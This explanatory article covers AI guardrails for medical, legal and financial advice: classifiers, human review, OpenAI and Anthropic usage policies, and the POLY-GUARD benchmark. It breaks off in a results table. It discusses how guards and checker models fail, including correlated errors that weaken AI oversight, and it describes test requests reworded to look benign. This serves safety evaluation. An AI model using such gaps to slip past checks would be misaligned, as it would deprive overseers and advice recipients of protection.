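# Content classifiers and mandatory human review for AI-generated medical, legal and financial advice

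## What the safeguards are and why they are layered

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about symptoms, contracts and savings as readily as any others, and many people rely on the answers. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025, and its *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports that 19% always or often relied on AI for medical advice, 17% for financial advice and 12% for legal advice. Many countries reserve much of this work for licensed professionals, at least when it involves individualised advice, meaning a diagnosis, recommendation or opinion applied to one person's circumstances rather than general information.

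Businesses that build AI advice into their products add guardrails, which are safeguards that block, change, flag or delay a model's output. One common kind is the content classifier, a model that labels prompts or answers as forbidden or risky. Another is review by a qualified person, such as a doctor or a solicitor. OpenAI's guidance page for developers, *Safety best practices*, recommends both.

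### From question to answer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) follows a question through an insurer's assistant. The user, an officer at the insurer, asks whether a home policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater, in Indian English) and what the status of a particular claim is. The application, which is the software the insurer built or bought, searches the company's policy documents and claim notes and combines what it finds with the officer's question and some standing instructions. It sends all of this to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. The model returns text, the application displays it, and the officer writes "not covered" on the file, so the policyholder's claim now depends on generated text.

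Safeguards can sit at several points along this route, and each has different information to work with.

| Position | Safeguard | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Input classifier | The user's message |
| Inside the model | Training to refuse or to add warnings | The message, the documents and the instructions |
| After the model | Output classifier | The answer, often with the question |
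| After the model | Grounding check, an automatic test of whether a given source supports the statements in an answer | The answer and the source |
| Between the answer and its use | Human reviewer | The draft, plus whatever records the business supplies |

Any of the automatic checks can end in escalation, which means handing the case from the AI system to a person.

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the officer that the policy covers the geyser. Either the search missed the exclusion clause and the model answered faithfully from incomplete documents, or the search retrieved the clause and the model contradicted it. A grounding check can catch the contradiction, but it will pass the answer based on incomplete documents because that answer agrees with them.

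### Two kinds of failure

Guardrails need to catch two kinds of faulty answer. The first is an answer on a subject that the business has forbidden or marked as risky, such as a drug dose from a shopping assistant. A classifier can learn to recognize these answers from examples because their wording usually identifies them. The second is an answer that is wrong for the person who asked, though it may stay on a permitted subject, keep a careful tone, and be right for somebody else.

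When a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a diabetic child's high blood sugar, extra insulin is often the correct answer. But if the child had a dose an hour ago, that insulin is still working, and a second dose can push blood sugar dangerously low. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* tested models on such questions. With a bare prompt, the share of answers with a potential safety failure ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. These failures became very rare when the prompt mentioned a recent dose or meal. A checker could require every answer to warn about earlier doses, but it could not identify from the text which children were in danger.

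The legal example comes from Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, which put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools for Which? in September 2025. Asked about a customer's rights when a builder does a bad job or keeps the deposit, Google's Gemini advised withholding money. The Which? experts advise against this, since it can deadlock the dispute and may put the customer in breach of contract. The size of that risk depends on the contract, which the model did not have. The tools also commonly overlooked differences in rules between the regions of the UK, so advice that is correct in England could mislead a reader in Scotland.

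In the same test, Laughlin asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the yearly limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the planted mistake and explained how to invest the full £25,000, while three other tools corrected it. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, so the example shows the kind of error that can occur, not how often it happens today. Nothing in the wording of the bad answers marks them as wrong. Still, an automatic check has a better chance here than in the other two cases, because a program can look up the ISA limit, while the builder's contract and the child's last dose are not on any public page.

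A classifier that sorts answers by subject is little help with medical, legal or financial advice, because it would label both a sound answer about insulin and a dangerous one as medical advice.

Automated checks also have a mathematical limit. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text. They prove that a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases meets that condition, but idealised policies that depend on whether an answer is true, or on what it would lead a reader to do, fail it, and every guard for such a policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. The theorem does not measure how often a guard errs in ordinary use, so an imperfect check may still be well worth having. Amer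 and colleagues conclude that a rule defined by meaning or effect is better written as a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use than as "never output X".

### What a check catches

A classifier typically returns a score, and a score above the threshold triggers an action, such as blocking the answer or sending it to a person. Recall is the share of bad items that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad, and it depends on how common bad items are as well as on the check.

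In a hypothetical example, an AI service writes 10,000 draft answers, of which 200 are seriously wrong. Its automatic check has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Illustrative figures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong drafts | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Acceptable drafts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All drafts | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

Precision is 120 out of 610, or about 20%. Because serious errors are rare, about four flags in five are false alarms, even though the check wrongly flags only one good draft in twenty. If 2,000 of the drafts were bad instead of 200, the same check would have a precision of 75%.

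Real systems face the same trade-off. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a design with two thresholds around a classifier called Jev, tested on 970 requests, some harmful and others that only sounded harmful. Jev blocked requests that scored above the upper threshold and let through those that scored below the lower one. The 79 requests in between (8.1%) each got an answer, which Jev then checked. This second check blocked 13 answers, of which seven were harmful and six were not.

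### The reviewer

In pre-delivery review, a qualified person must approve or change the output before anyone relies on it. In retrospective review, a person checks all or a sample of the outputs after they have taken effect. Only pre-delivery review can stop a wrong answer from reaching the user. Retrospective review lets the business repair some of the harm and see how often its system errs, but checking only a sample gives little protection. A random 5% of the 10,000 illustrative drafts would include about ten of the 200 serious errors, leaving about 190 unexamined.

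The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of this and more. MBIE's *Use and outputs*, guidance from New Zealand's business ministry, advises that a person should always be involved in big decisions about money, health or the law. That person may make every final decision or look only at high-risk or low-confidence results. In the illustration, a reviewer who reads only flagged drafts sees 610 of them but never sees the 80 bad ones that the check let through. Reading every draft may not be feasible, though, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that human review is often impractical in chat applications with millions of users.

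Reviewers who read a draft may still miss its errors. The catch rate, the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, depends partly on time and information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a chatbot assessing the blood thinner warfarin for a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Even an experienced doctor needs time and close attention to judge such an answer. OpenAI tells developers to give reviewers whatever they need to verify an output, such as the original notes behind a summary.

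Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, also lowers the catch rate. The size of this effect varies a lot between settings, but a low catch rate is realistic. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, evaluators found 115 potentially harmful AI responses and judged that clinicians had not used the harmful advice in 48 of them (42%).

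### Multiplying the layers

Every safeguard misses something, so businesses layer them, a strategy that safety engineers call defence in depth. Suppose that in the illustration a reviewer reads every draft that the automatic check let through and catches a third of the serious errors. Of the 80 errors that the check missed, the reviewer catches about 27, and about 53 reach users. The same result comes from multiplying the miss rates. The check misses 40% of the 200 errors and the reviewer misses 67% of those, so together they miss about 27%.

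This count assumes that staff deal correctly with all 120 bad drafts that the check flagged. Four in every five flags are false alarms, so staff may miss some of the real errors. If they approved a quarter of those bad drafts, another 30 errors would go out.

The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that the reviewer is no worse at spotting the errors the check missed than at spotting any others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption matters. Ten layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent. If they always fail on the same cases, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of the layers add nothing. In the smaller illustration, the same catch rates for the check and the reviewer can also lead to very different results. A reviewer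 who would catch a third of all 200 errors would catch about 67. If the check also flags all 67, 80 errors still get through, but if the check misses all 67, only 13 do.

One problem with layering is that some layers cannot detect a given fault at all. Darapaneni and colleagues ran a simulation, using detection rates they chose themselves, in which only the grounding check reduced fabricated answers, from 30% of test questions to 12%. The input and output checks did not reduce them, but together wrongly blocked 4.9% of legitimate requests. Similarly, a classifier that sorts by subject misses close to 100% of advice that is wrong for one particular person, so adding it barely lowers the combined miss rate. A product with four safeguards may therefore have only one that can catch such advice, the human reviewer.

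Other errors, most likely those in fluent text, are hard for every layer to catch. In a later Which? test of five chatbots on personal finance, Perplexity's answers scored 68% for clarity and context and 58% for accuracy. Copilot, the clearest of the five, was one of two that quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. A clear answer with an old tax rate contains nothing that a classifier of risky subjects would flag, and a hurried reader may well find it convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

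Adding a second model as a checker helps less than it would if the two models made unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A checker of a different type may also share the first model's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared Jev with LLMs as graders, the LLMs repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

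People may check less carefully because another check exists. Hospitals have long seen this when two nurses must verify certain drugs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that the second check is often not independent of the first and that responsibility can shift between the two nurses. They also report that there is still too little evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors compared with a single check.

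Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, measured the effect with a machine as the first checker. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the faults. The robot's marks were right until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects. Students working alone missed 16% of those five on average, and students checking after the robot missed 34%. Both groups had searched nearly the whole surface of the boards, so a supervisor watching how much they inspected would not have noticed the difference. The sample was small and checking circuit boards is very different from reviewing medical or legal drafts, but the result shows why a catch rate measured on people working alone may not hold once they review work that a good automatic check has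 already screened.

Engineers can likewise rely less on the classifier because a reviewer follows it. A business that knows a doctor will read every draft has a reason to raise its classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms. If that lowered recall in the illustration from 60% to 50%, and the doctor, trusting the classifier, caught a quarter of the remaining errors instead of a third, 75 wrong answers would reach users instead of 53.

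## The rules OpenAI and Anthropic set in November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both require human involvement in much of the individualised advice that their models are used to give. Each company sets this requirement in its usage policy, a list of forbidden uses and required safeguards that every customer accepts. The requirement is a contract term, not a law, and a customer who breaks it can lose access to the models. Both companies rewrote their policies in autumn 2026, with Anthropic's taking effect on 12 November and OpenAI's on 20 November. Neither policy requires a content classifier.

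### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets extra requirements for what the company calls high-risk AI recommendations. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. Checking a sample of answers afterwards would not be enough. To be qualified, the reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the work legally requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result's accuracy. The business must also tell the individual clearly that AI played a part, although it need not name Claude, Anthropic's model.

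Anthropic lists eleven areas in which a recommendation counts as high-risk. Three of them cover professional advice:

- Legal: telling an individual what their rights, duties or liabilities are, or what to do in a particular matter, and preparing documents for that person to sign or file.
- Medical: diagnosing a condition, recommending or changing a treatment or dose, and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results, for instance to decide how urgently they need care. Mental health counts too.
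- Financial: a personalised recommendation to buy, sell, hold or divide money among specific investment products, advice on a person's own taxes, and preparing their tax return.

The other eight areas mostly concern decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim or hire an applicant.

Work related to these areas needs no review if it does not make a recommendation. A business may explain what a law says or how a treatment works, as long as the model does not apply the explanation to one person's circumstances. Claude may help a patient understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given. Internal drafting, research and summaries are also exempt unless they are the final recommendation, so a solicitor's office can have Claude summarise a case file without anyone signing off the summary.

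Whether advice is general or individualised does not determine whether it is safe. The parent of a diabetic child in the earlier insulin example could read an accurate general explanation that insulin lowers high blood sugar and still give a second dose too soon. Anthropic's policy does not require anyone to review that explanation.

Another exemption covers four kinds of decision that wholly favour the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a health service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. If an insurer's system concludes that a policy covers a burst geyser, the insurer can pay at once. If the system refuses the claim or offers only part of the money, a qualified person must review the decision first. A wrong payment costs the insurer rather than the policyholder, so the exemption saves reviewers'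 time for errors that hurt the individual. The exemption does not cover medical, legal or financial advice of any kind. It also leaves out loan approvals, perhaps because a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it.

Much depends on the word "meaningfully", which Anthropic does not define. The policy sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many drafts one person may approve in a day. Anthropic does not ask businesses to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch or to keep records of what reviewers changed. Even visible diligence would be weak evidence of a good review, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

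### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers the same subject in two short clauses. One forbids customers to build or offer AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also forbids them to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The other forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Such actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The sensitive areas include medicine, law, insurance, credit and other financial activities.

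OpenAI's advice clause applies only where the law requires a licence to give the advice, so the same product may need a professional in one country but not in another. Anthropic defines the covered activities without reference to licensing, and considers licences only when deciding who may review the output. For example, where anyone may prepare tax returns for a fee, OpenAI's clause does not apply to an AI tax preparer, but Anthropic still requires a person with relevant training or experience to check each return.

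"Appropriate involvement" is also a looser requirement than review. For example, a doctor might write the questions that a health chatbot asks and read a sample of its conversations every month without approving any of its answers. OpenAI does not explain whether this would be enough. The actions clause does require "human review", but does not mention the reviewer's training. OpenAI's rules include no list of exempt uses like Anthropic's and no general duty to tell people that AI helped produce the advice they receive. However, OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners case by case.

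### Three products under both policies

The differences are easier to see in particular products. The table assumes that each one serves private individuals and gives individualised advice.

| Product | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom chatbot | A qualified person reviews each answer before the user sees it | A licensed professional is involved, if such advice needs a licence |
| Contract drafter | A qualified person reviews each contract before the customer gets it | A licensed professional is involved, if drafting counts as practising law; a person reviews any high-stakes filing |
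| Portfolio adviser | A qualified person reviews each recommendation of specific investments | A licensed professional is involved, if such advice needs a licence; a person reviews high-stakes trades |

Anthropic's rule affects symptom chatbots most, because their main attraction is an immediate answer. If a user writes that she has had chest pain since the morning, telling her to call an ambulance means interpreting her symptoms to judge their urgency. Read literally, the policy requires a qualified person to approve even that reply, and it has no exception for emergencies. Developers can avoid this requirement by showing the same emergency message to everyone who mentions chest pain, because Anthropic exempts fixed rules in which the model exercises no judgment about the individual.

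For everything else, the developer can hold answers in a queue for a clinician or restrict the chatbot to general information. A restricted chatbot needs a way to detect when an answer moves from describing how appendicitis usually starts to suggesting that the user has it. A content classifier could do this if its developers trained it to separate general statements from individualised ones, which is a different task from sorting answers by subject. Anthropic does not require such a classifier, but a chatbot that relies on the general-information exemption depends either on a check of this kind or on the model itself to avoid giving diagnoses, because any diagnosis that isn't caught reaches the user unreviewed.

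Whether the contract drafter needs a reviewer depends on its customer. Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer if a self-employed designer wants a contract to sign with a client. The requirement probably does not apply if a manufacturer wants a supply contract with another company, since Anthropic exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual. A law firm can treat early drafts as internal work, but a lawyer must review the version that goes to a private client, as lawyers would be expected to do under professional rules anyway.

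Applying OpenAI's advice clause to the contract drafter raises the question of when preparing legal documents with software counts as practising law, which courts have struggled with for decades. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms from customers' answers, was not practising law without authorisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). A tool that uses an OpenAI model to fill in forms this way might therefore need no lawyer in that state. A tool that chooses and words the clauses itself does more than LegalZoom did, and other states define legal practice differently.

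A portfolio adviser that tells a saver to put 70% of her money in one named fund and 30% in another clearly meets Anthropic's definition of a financial recommendation, while an app that explains how shares differ from bonds does not. Personal advice that names no investment product, such as to pay off a credit card before investing or to keep a year's salary in cash, appears to fall outside the definition, although for many people it matters more than the choice of fund.

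The two companies' rules also differ on trading. Some investment services regularly restore a portfolio to fixed proportions. Anthropic's exemption for fixed formulas would let software do this without review. OpenAI's actions clause explicitly mentions transactions and has no such exemption, so a person has to check the trades if OpenAI's model places them and they are large enough to be high-stakes for the saver.

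### How the wording changed

OpenAI used to examine its customers' products itself. In March 2021 it added detailed requirements for each kind of use to its policy, and by March 2022 it had a procedure called App Review. In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began monitoring for violations after launch, using automated and manual checks. Since then, customers have had to judge whether a product needs a professional involved.

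Until October 2025, OpenAI's policy barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional". On 29 October 2025, OpenAI merged its product rules into one policy, which banned "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The new wording was looser because it required involvement rather than review and no longer named financial advice.

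Many people mistook a rule about what customers may do for a new ban on what the model would answer. Kalshi, a betting platform, posted that ChatGPT "will no longer provide health or legal advice", and later deleted the post. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, replied that the policy on such advice was "not a new change to our terms", according to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*. Some lawyers had already celebrated, but Bloomberg Government called their celebrations premature and inaccurate because ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. Seven weeks later, the heading of the law firm KJK's client note, *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025), still said that OpenAI "Bans Personalized Professional Advice".

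The November 2026 version makes that confusion less likely. It refers to building or offering a tool for others, which describes a business, whereas the earlier term "provision" of advice could describe almost any use, including a person's private question. OpenAI also widened the clause on automation from "decisions" to "actions". ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, still recorded "decisions" in July 2026. The new word suits AI agents, which can file a form or place a trade without anyone separately deciding to do so.

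Anthropic's rule has narrowed over time. An older version of its policy required a qualified professional to review any content that a business in a high-risk field gave its consumers. The *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 2024, required review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals, and encouraged it for other content. It described the high-risk fields broadly, so "legal" covered any integration related to legal interpretation. In August 2025, the *Usage policy update* (2025) added that the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses.

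Rijo (2026) compared the two latest versions in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and found that the 2026 text replaced seven broad categories with the eleven specific areas. Automated journalism, which had needed human review before publication, no longer appears on the list. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. That is fair for the definitions, but some changes have practical effects. The new version exempts favourable decisions, which the 2024 version did not. It also accepts any reviewer with suitable training or experience unless the law requires a licence, whereas the 2024 version asked for a "qualified professional in that field". But it is stricter about the reviewer's authority, which must now include the power to change the output. This rules out anyone who can only pass it on.

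Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, points out that now that the rules are more precise, a customer or a firm's own legal department can cite their explicit wording against the team that built the product.

### Where classifiers appear

Both companies recommend classifiers, but only in guidance. Anthropic's help page *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* suggests that developers use Claude as a moderation filter and have a qualified professional review sensitive material before it reaches consumers. Anthropic says this is because its own safety features "are not failsafe" and it regards its customers as a second line of defence. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends moderation and human review, and treats review as especially important in high-stakes fields.

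The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy resembles OpenAI's actions clause. It bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in fields such as healthcare, finance and law unless a human supervises. One person may supervise a system that makes thousands of decisions, so supervision can be lighter than reviewing every output. Because the policy covers only harmful decisions, approvals can be automatic, as they can under Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions. The policy does not require customers to install a classifier.

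The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends both safeguards in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* of July 2024, a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile suggests using fixed rules or further machine-learning models to filter out harmful or false content. It also suggests human moderation where appropriate, particularly where models are known to perform poorly, and lists automation bias among the risks of pairing people with AI. The profile is voluntary and sets no recall or catch rate for either safeguard.

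| Document | Content classifier | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Not required | Required for high-risk recommendations |
| OpenAI's usage policy | Not required | Required for high-stakes actions; professional "involvement" for licensed advice |
| Google's policy (December 2024) | Not required | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer guidance | Recommended | Recommended |
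| NIST's profile | Recommended | Recommended |

The providers also run their own automatic checks. Anthropic mentions real-time safeguards that can block an output, and it lets approved customers apply for adjusted versions of them. It names two such programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where the concern is that users will misuse correct answers rather than receive answers that are wrong for them.

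### Why the companies require a person

The most obvious reason for human review is that models make errors. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which introduced the company's high-risk section, explained that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. A reviewer with access to the person's records can also supply facts that the model lacks.

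Licensing law is another reason. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note to clients, sets the 2025 versions of both policies beside a series of new US state laws:

- California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers AI-generated messages to patients that contain clinical information. They must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human provider, unless a licensed professional has read and approved them.
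- California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers and businesses to suggest falsely that an AI system holds a medical licence.
- An Illinois law of 2025 bars AI from providing therapy unless a licensed professional delivers the service. Nevada and Utah have also banned or strictly regulated therapy by chatbot.

OpenAI's new sentence about professional credentials closely matches the second California law but applies to every profession. The first California law lets a provider choose between a disclaimer and a professional's approval, whereas Anthropic requires both review and disclosure. A clinic that sends unreviewed AI messages with the proper disclaimer could therefore comply with that law and still breach Anthropic's policy if the messages contain individual medical advice. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight for some uses, including credit scoring.

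For legal advice, the pressure from the law is real but vague, because US states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law and each defines it differently. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that definitions often amount to "what lawyers do", and doubted that Google had been practising law whenever someone searched for a case. The same article describes a non-lawyer who was convicted in 1967 for publishing a best-selling book of estate-planning advice, a conviction that was overturned on appeal on free-speech grounds. A provider that cannot predict what a court would count as practising law has good reason to ask for a licensed professional and leave the customer to work out when one is necessary.

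A named reviewer also gives an injured person someone to hold accountable. Anthropic states that the qualified person remains responsible for what the business delivers or decides. A professional who signs off on bad advice may face regulatory discipline or a malpractice claim, whereas a model has no licence to lose. This arrangement is fair to reviewers only if they have enough time and information to find the errors, and neither policy requires the business to provide them.

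Holding customers accountable reduces the provider's exposure to liability. Baker Donelson read OpenAI's 2025 changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI wanted to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Davis added that a malpractice suit normally requires some agreement to give legal advice, which the terms help OpenAI to deny. Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel said OpenAI might even countersue a user for breaking its terms, but he was unsure that any of this would hold up in court. OpenAI did not answer Bloomberg Government's question about its intentions.

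The rule could be useful even if providers adopted it out of fear of lawsuits. A provider that fears lawsuits and a patient who fears a wrong dose both want a competent doctor to read the draft. But the patient has more reason to care how well the doctor reads it, because a signature may be enough to shift liability away from the provider, while the patient is protected only if the doctor catches a high share of the errors.

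### Enforcement and direct use

The rules are difficult to enforce because the review takes place where the provider cannot see it. When a clinic sends Claude a patient's symptoms, Anthropic's systems can examine the request and the answer, but these may be identical whether a doctor then spent five minutes on the answer, clicked "approve" after two seconds or never received it. Inspecting customers' review logs would help, but neither policy requires such logs or describes inspections.

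Anthropic's new policy allows penalties if the company suspects a violation, while the previous one allowed them if it learned of one, as Rijo noted. A patient's complaint or a product's advertising could give grounds for suspicion. Anthropic also added warnings and usage limits to the possible penalties, which suit doubtful cases better than cutting off a clinic's access. OpenAI also monitors for violations and lets customers appeal. These powers may deter an app that openly offers instant diagnoses with no clinician, but they are much less likely to reveal that a tired reviewer is approving everything.

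The rules also do not affect most direct use of chatbots. If a man asks ChatGPT whether his rash is serious, OpenAI's advice clause does not apply to him, because he is not building or offering a tool for others. It does not apply to OpenAI either, because the policy governs its customers' conduct rather than its own. If he asks a start-up's app that runs on the same model, the start-up may need a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy formally covers people who use the Claude app, but its review requirement makes little sense for someone asking about his own health, because he would have to find a doctor to approve the answer before he read it.

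OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not engaged in professional practice. Singhal wrote that it "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. The company also describes its usage policies as one part of a wider set of safeguards. Its argument has some force, because requiring a professional for every question would deprive many people of explanations they could not otherwise get. But the distinction between understanding and advice is less clear in use than in the policy, because ChatGPT will apply the law or medicine to the user's own facts if asked. FindLaw observed after the October 2025 update that the models would continue to provide what users ask for.

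Roberts expected the 2025 terms to hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice regardless of the policy. They have no lawyer to review its drafts, and may have turned to the chatbot for that reason.

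## Content classifiers tested on finance and law: the POLY-GUARD benchmark

OpenAI and Anthropic recommend content classifiers to their customers, and several companies offer ready-made ones. Their quality on financial and legal questions varies widely. In POLY-GUARD, a 2025 test of 19 classifiers, the best one on finance caught 86% of the forbidden requests, and three caught none. Nearly all of those requests sought help with fraud, forgery or other misconduct, so the test barely measures how well classifiers catch wrong advice given to an honest user. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 address that problem more directly.

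### How a classifier is built

Meta released the first version of its classifier Llama Guard in December 2023. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) began by listing six hazard categories and describing what each one allows and forbids. The categories were violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The list did not include professional advice.

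To get labelled examples, they took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had a Llama model write answers, some cooperating and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who specialise in provoking harmful output, then labelled every message and every answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 pairs. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 messages about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

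The team then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on three quarters of the examples and kept the rest for testing. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. The classifier receives an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's answer, followed by the list of categories and the conversation. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories involved. In one of the paper's examples, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo falls under criminal planning.

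A developer compares the threshold with the probability that the classifier assigns to "unsafe" before it writes its first word. The developer also chooses what happens next. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a milder option than blocking or escalation: the application puts the classifier's explanation before the user's question and sends both to the model. A false alarm then does less damage because the user still gets an answer.

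### Specialised advice and the disclaimer

Content classifiers came to cover professional advice through MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities. Its safety benchmark AILuminate tests chatbots on 12 hazards, one of which is "specialized advice" on financial, medical, legal or electoral matters. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in the Bloomberg study *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* that Llama Guard 3 adopted the MLCommons categories. The definition is still used. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a newer classifier whose "harmful advice" category contains all of MLCommons's "specialized advice", plus other harm that comes in the form of advice.

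*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) allows a chatbot to give specialised advice if the response includes a disclaimer anywhere, for example that the text may be inaccurate or that the user should consult a professional. The same advice without a disclaimer is a violation, and so is a statement that a dangerous activity is categorically safe. Labellers must ignore whether the advice appears to be true, and Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not test.

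The rule can favour a wrong answer over a correct one. For example, one question in the Which? test asked about investing a "£25k annual Isa allowance", when the limit was £20,000. A chatbot that explains how to invest the full £25,000 passes if it also suggests seeing a financial adviser, while one that corrects the limit and gives sound advice fails without that suggestion.

Labellers with no medical or legal training can apply the rule, and a disclaimer may prompt some readers to check the advice. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that the rule may make sense as a baseline for providers of general-purpose models, but they doubt that it suits financial firms, which have their own legal duties. A firm that recommends an investment may have to make sure that it is suitable for the client, and adding a disclaimer doesn't meet that duty.

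### From policy documents to test requests

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of forbidden content from more than 150 published policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. The five finance documents include an oversight report from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, and a US Treasury report on AI. The seven legal documents include the American Bar Association's opinion on generative AI and guidance for judges in England and Wales.

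For finance and law, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the documents, two pages at a time, into 706 finance rules and 200 legal rules, each beginning "LLMs should not". For every rule, the model wrote five requests that broke it and five that complied with it, making 7,060 finance requests and 2,000 legal ones. Because the violating and compliant requests for each rule deal with the same subject, a classifier cannot do well just by spotting words such as "money laundering".

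The forbidden requests were too obvious at first, so Kang and colleagues had them reworded to sound well-meaning without changing what was requested. They also collected o4-mini's answers to the requests and discarded the refusals, leaving 5,794 finance conversations and 1,658 legal ones.

The instructions for extracting rules, headed "Adversarial Misuse Only", told the model to look for ways someone could use an LLM to commit or assist misconduct, such as insider trading, falsified accounts, forged evidence or coached perjury. They also told it to skip routine professional duties, including checks on whether an investment suits a client. The test can therefore include a request to invent a court case, but not a lawyer's honest question that an LLM answers with an invented case.

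### What the 19 classifiers caught

Kang and colleagues ran each classifier with its default settings and reported recall and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had a recall of 86.0% and an F1 of 90.4% in finance, which implies a precision of about 95.3%. Given 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 acceptable requests, a classifier with these scores would catch 860 of the forbidden ones and wrongly flag about 43 of the acceptable ones.

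The table shows selected results. The false positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from F1 and recall, assuming that half of the items were forbidden.

| Classifier | Finance: F1 / recall | Law: F1 / recall | Implied false positive rate: finance / law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4 / 86.0 | 80.2 / 74.3 | 4% / 11% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.5 / 77.1 | 76.4 / 63.8 | 1% / 3% |
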